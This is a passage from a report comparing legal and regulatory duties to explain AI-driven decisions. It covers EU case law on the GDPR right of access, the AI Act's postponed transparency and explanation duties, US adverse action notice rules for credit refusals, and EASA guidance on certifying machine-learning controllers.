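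The judgment gives the customer less help in checking an explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify it, and the Court's answer contains no such general requirement. If a company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally block access is incompatible with this. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025), expects further questions about when and how such consultations should happen, and more work for the authorities. The procedure at least puts the evidence before an authority or court that can order tests, which an applicant usually can't do.

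The Court wants people to understand a decision so that they can contest it, but the counterfactuals it suggests only partly serve that purpose. As Freiesleben and colleagues proved, a counterfactual doesn't establish that a decision was wrong. It helps an applicant who can change her circumstances or show that the bank recorded them incorrectly, but not one who believes that the policy misjudged a correct file. She needs to know more about the principles behind the decision. The judgment also requires an explanation of those principles, but doesn't describe them in detail.

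### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for uses it classes as high-risk, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the business using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. In lending, this information is meant for the bank rather than its customers.

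Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets the person affected ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The GDPR right that the Court of Justice interpreted concerns decisions that software makes alone, whereas Article 86 would also cover a refusal by a loan officer who relied on a score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

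An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements for developers to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 13, but it applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, so an applicant would probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027 and for now has to use the GDPR.

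### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle an applicant to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the required score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) officially interprets this duty in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is close to the European phrase "actually applied". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, not from the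 scoring stage.

A lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can give the reason as "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence", so the applicant learns which entry to check but not what would have been acceptable. The CFPB advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

For scoring systems, the official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The choice can change the letter, as these invented figures show:

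| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 (5 higher) | 35 (15 higher) |
| Existing debt | 15 | 25 (10 higher) | 26 (11 higher) |
| Length of residence | 5 | 8 (3 higher) | 10 (5 higher) |

Under the first method, the main reason is debt. Under the second, it is payment history. The lender may use either.

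This is the problem of the reference set again. When a score adds up points, each factor's shortfall against the comparison group equals the size of its SHAP value, with that group as the reference set. US lenders could therefore give such reasons before SHAP existed, because a points system shows how much each factor contributed. A network has no separate points for debt or payment history, so a lender has to use a substitute. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it is unclear what a lender would compare the substitute's results with when the model is a network.

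The official interpretation requires the reasons a lender gives to relate only to factors that its system actually scored. A lender could break this rule by relying on the version of SHAP that averages only over states that actually occur. That version can credit a feature that the policy never reads, and the lender might then give that feature as a reason.

### Does the 2022 statement on post-hoc explanations still stand?

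The CFPB once addressed post-hoc methods directly, in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms. It concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In an endnote, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which it warned might be impossible for less interpretable models.

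The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use for refusals (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In its notice of withdrawal, the CFPB (2025) objected to the improper use of guidance in general and argued that agencies should create binding obligations through regulations and individual cases.

Lenders must still give accurate reasons after the circular's withdrawal, because the Act, the regulation and the official interpretation all require them. A lender can hardly know that its reasons are accurate without testing the method that produced them, so the endnote's conclusion follows fairly directly from the remaining rules. But a lender's critics now have to argue the point themselves. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

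Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the bureau issued a new circular to the same effect in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk management services to lenders, and the article's description of the new circular closely resembles the withdrawn one. A lender should look for the official text before relying on this account.

The CFPB has since changed other parts of Regulation B. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results, even without proof of intent. People who suspect discrimination may now have to rely more on evidence of how the lender reached its decisions.

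An accurate reason for a credit denial may not reveal discrimination. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rental and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter that gives "rental history" as the reason may describe the policy correctly without showing that rental history stands in for race. Detecting that requires tests on many applicants.

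### Certifying a learned controller

Aviation certifiers depend much less on reasons for individual actions, because they have to decide whether a system is safe before it is used. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (second issue, 2024) sets out an approach for systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but not for more advanced automation.

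Engineers normally trace each piece of aviation software back to a written requirement. They can't do this for the weights of a trained network, so EASA proposes "learning assurance". The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data represent those conditions, and provides evidence that the model will perform well on new data and remain stable when its inputs vary.

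Oksanen's steering policy shows why the operating conditions matter. It failed on most test paths when moved to a tractor with slower steering. If the developer had stated the range of steering delays in advance, a certifier would have known that the original evidence did not cover the slower tractor, without needing an explanation of any single steering command.

Under EASA's approach, pilots and other users need relevant information about the system's output in time to act on it. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need more detail, including recorded data, to work out afterwards why the system behaved as it did. Such explanations add to the evidence from testing but can't replace it.

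The concept paper is not binding. It covers models that learn from existing data and leaves reinforcement learning for later, although many learned controllers are trained that way. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards formal rules.

### Reasons, understanding or performance

The regimes ask for three different things, and some ask for more than one.

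| Main demand | Regime | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it | Binding |
| Reasons for one decision | US credit law | Binding, though the CFPB has withdrawn its statement on post-hoc methods |
| Reasons for one decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Probably little practical effect before December 2027 |
| Understanding of the model | AI Act, Article 13 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
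| Understanding of the model, with evidence of performance | SR 26-2 | Guidance without an enforceable standard |
| Understanding of the model, with safeguards where it falls short | Insurance supervisors' options | Guidance for supervisors and insurers |
| Understanding of the model, with exceptions for much better performance | Financial Stability Institute paper | Proposal |
| Evidence of performance, with explanations in support | EASA's concept paper | Non-binding guidance |

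None of these regimes bans neural policies, and none accepts a post-hoc explanation merely because it comes from a recognised method. The two that bind lenders today concern individual decisions, where good average performance doesn't excuse giving a false reason. A US bank's validator could follow SR 26-2 and approve a network because it did well against a benchmark, and the bank might still be unable to write an accurate refusal letter.
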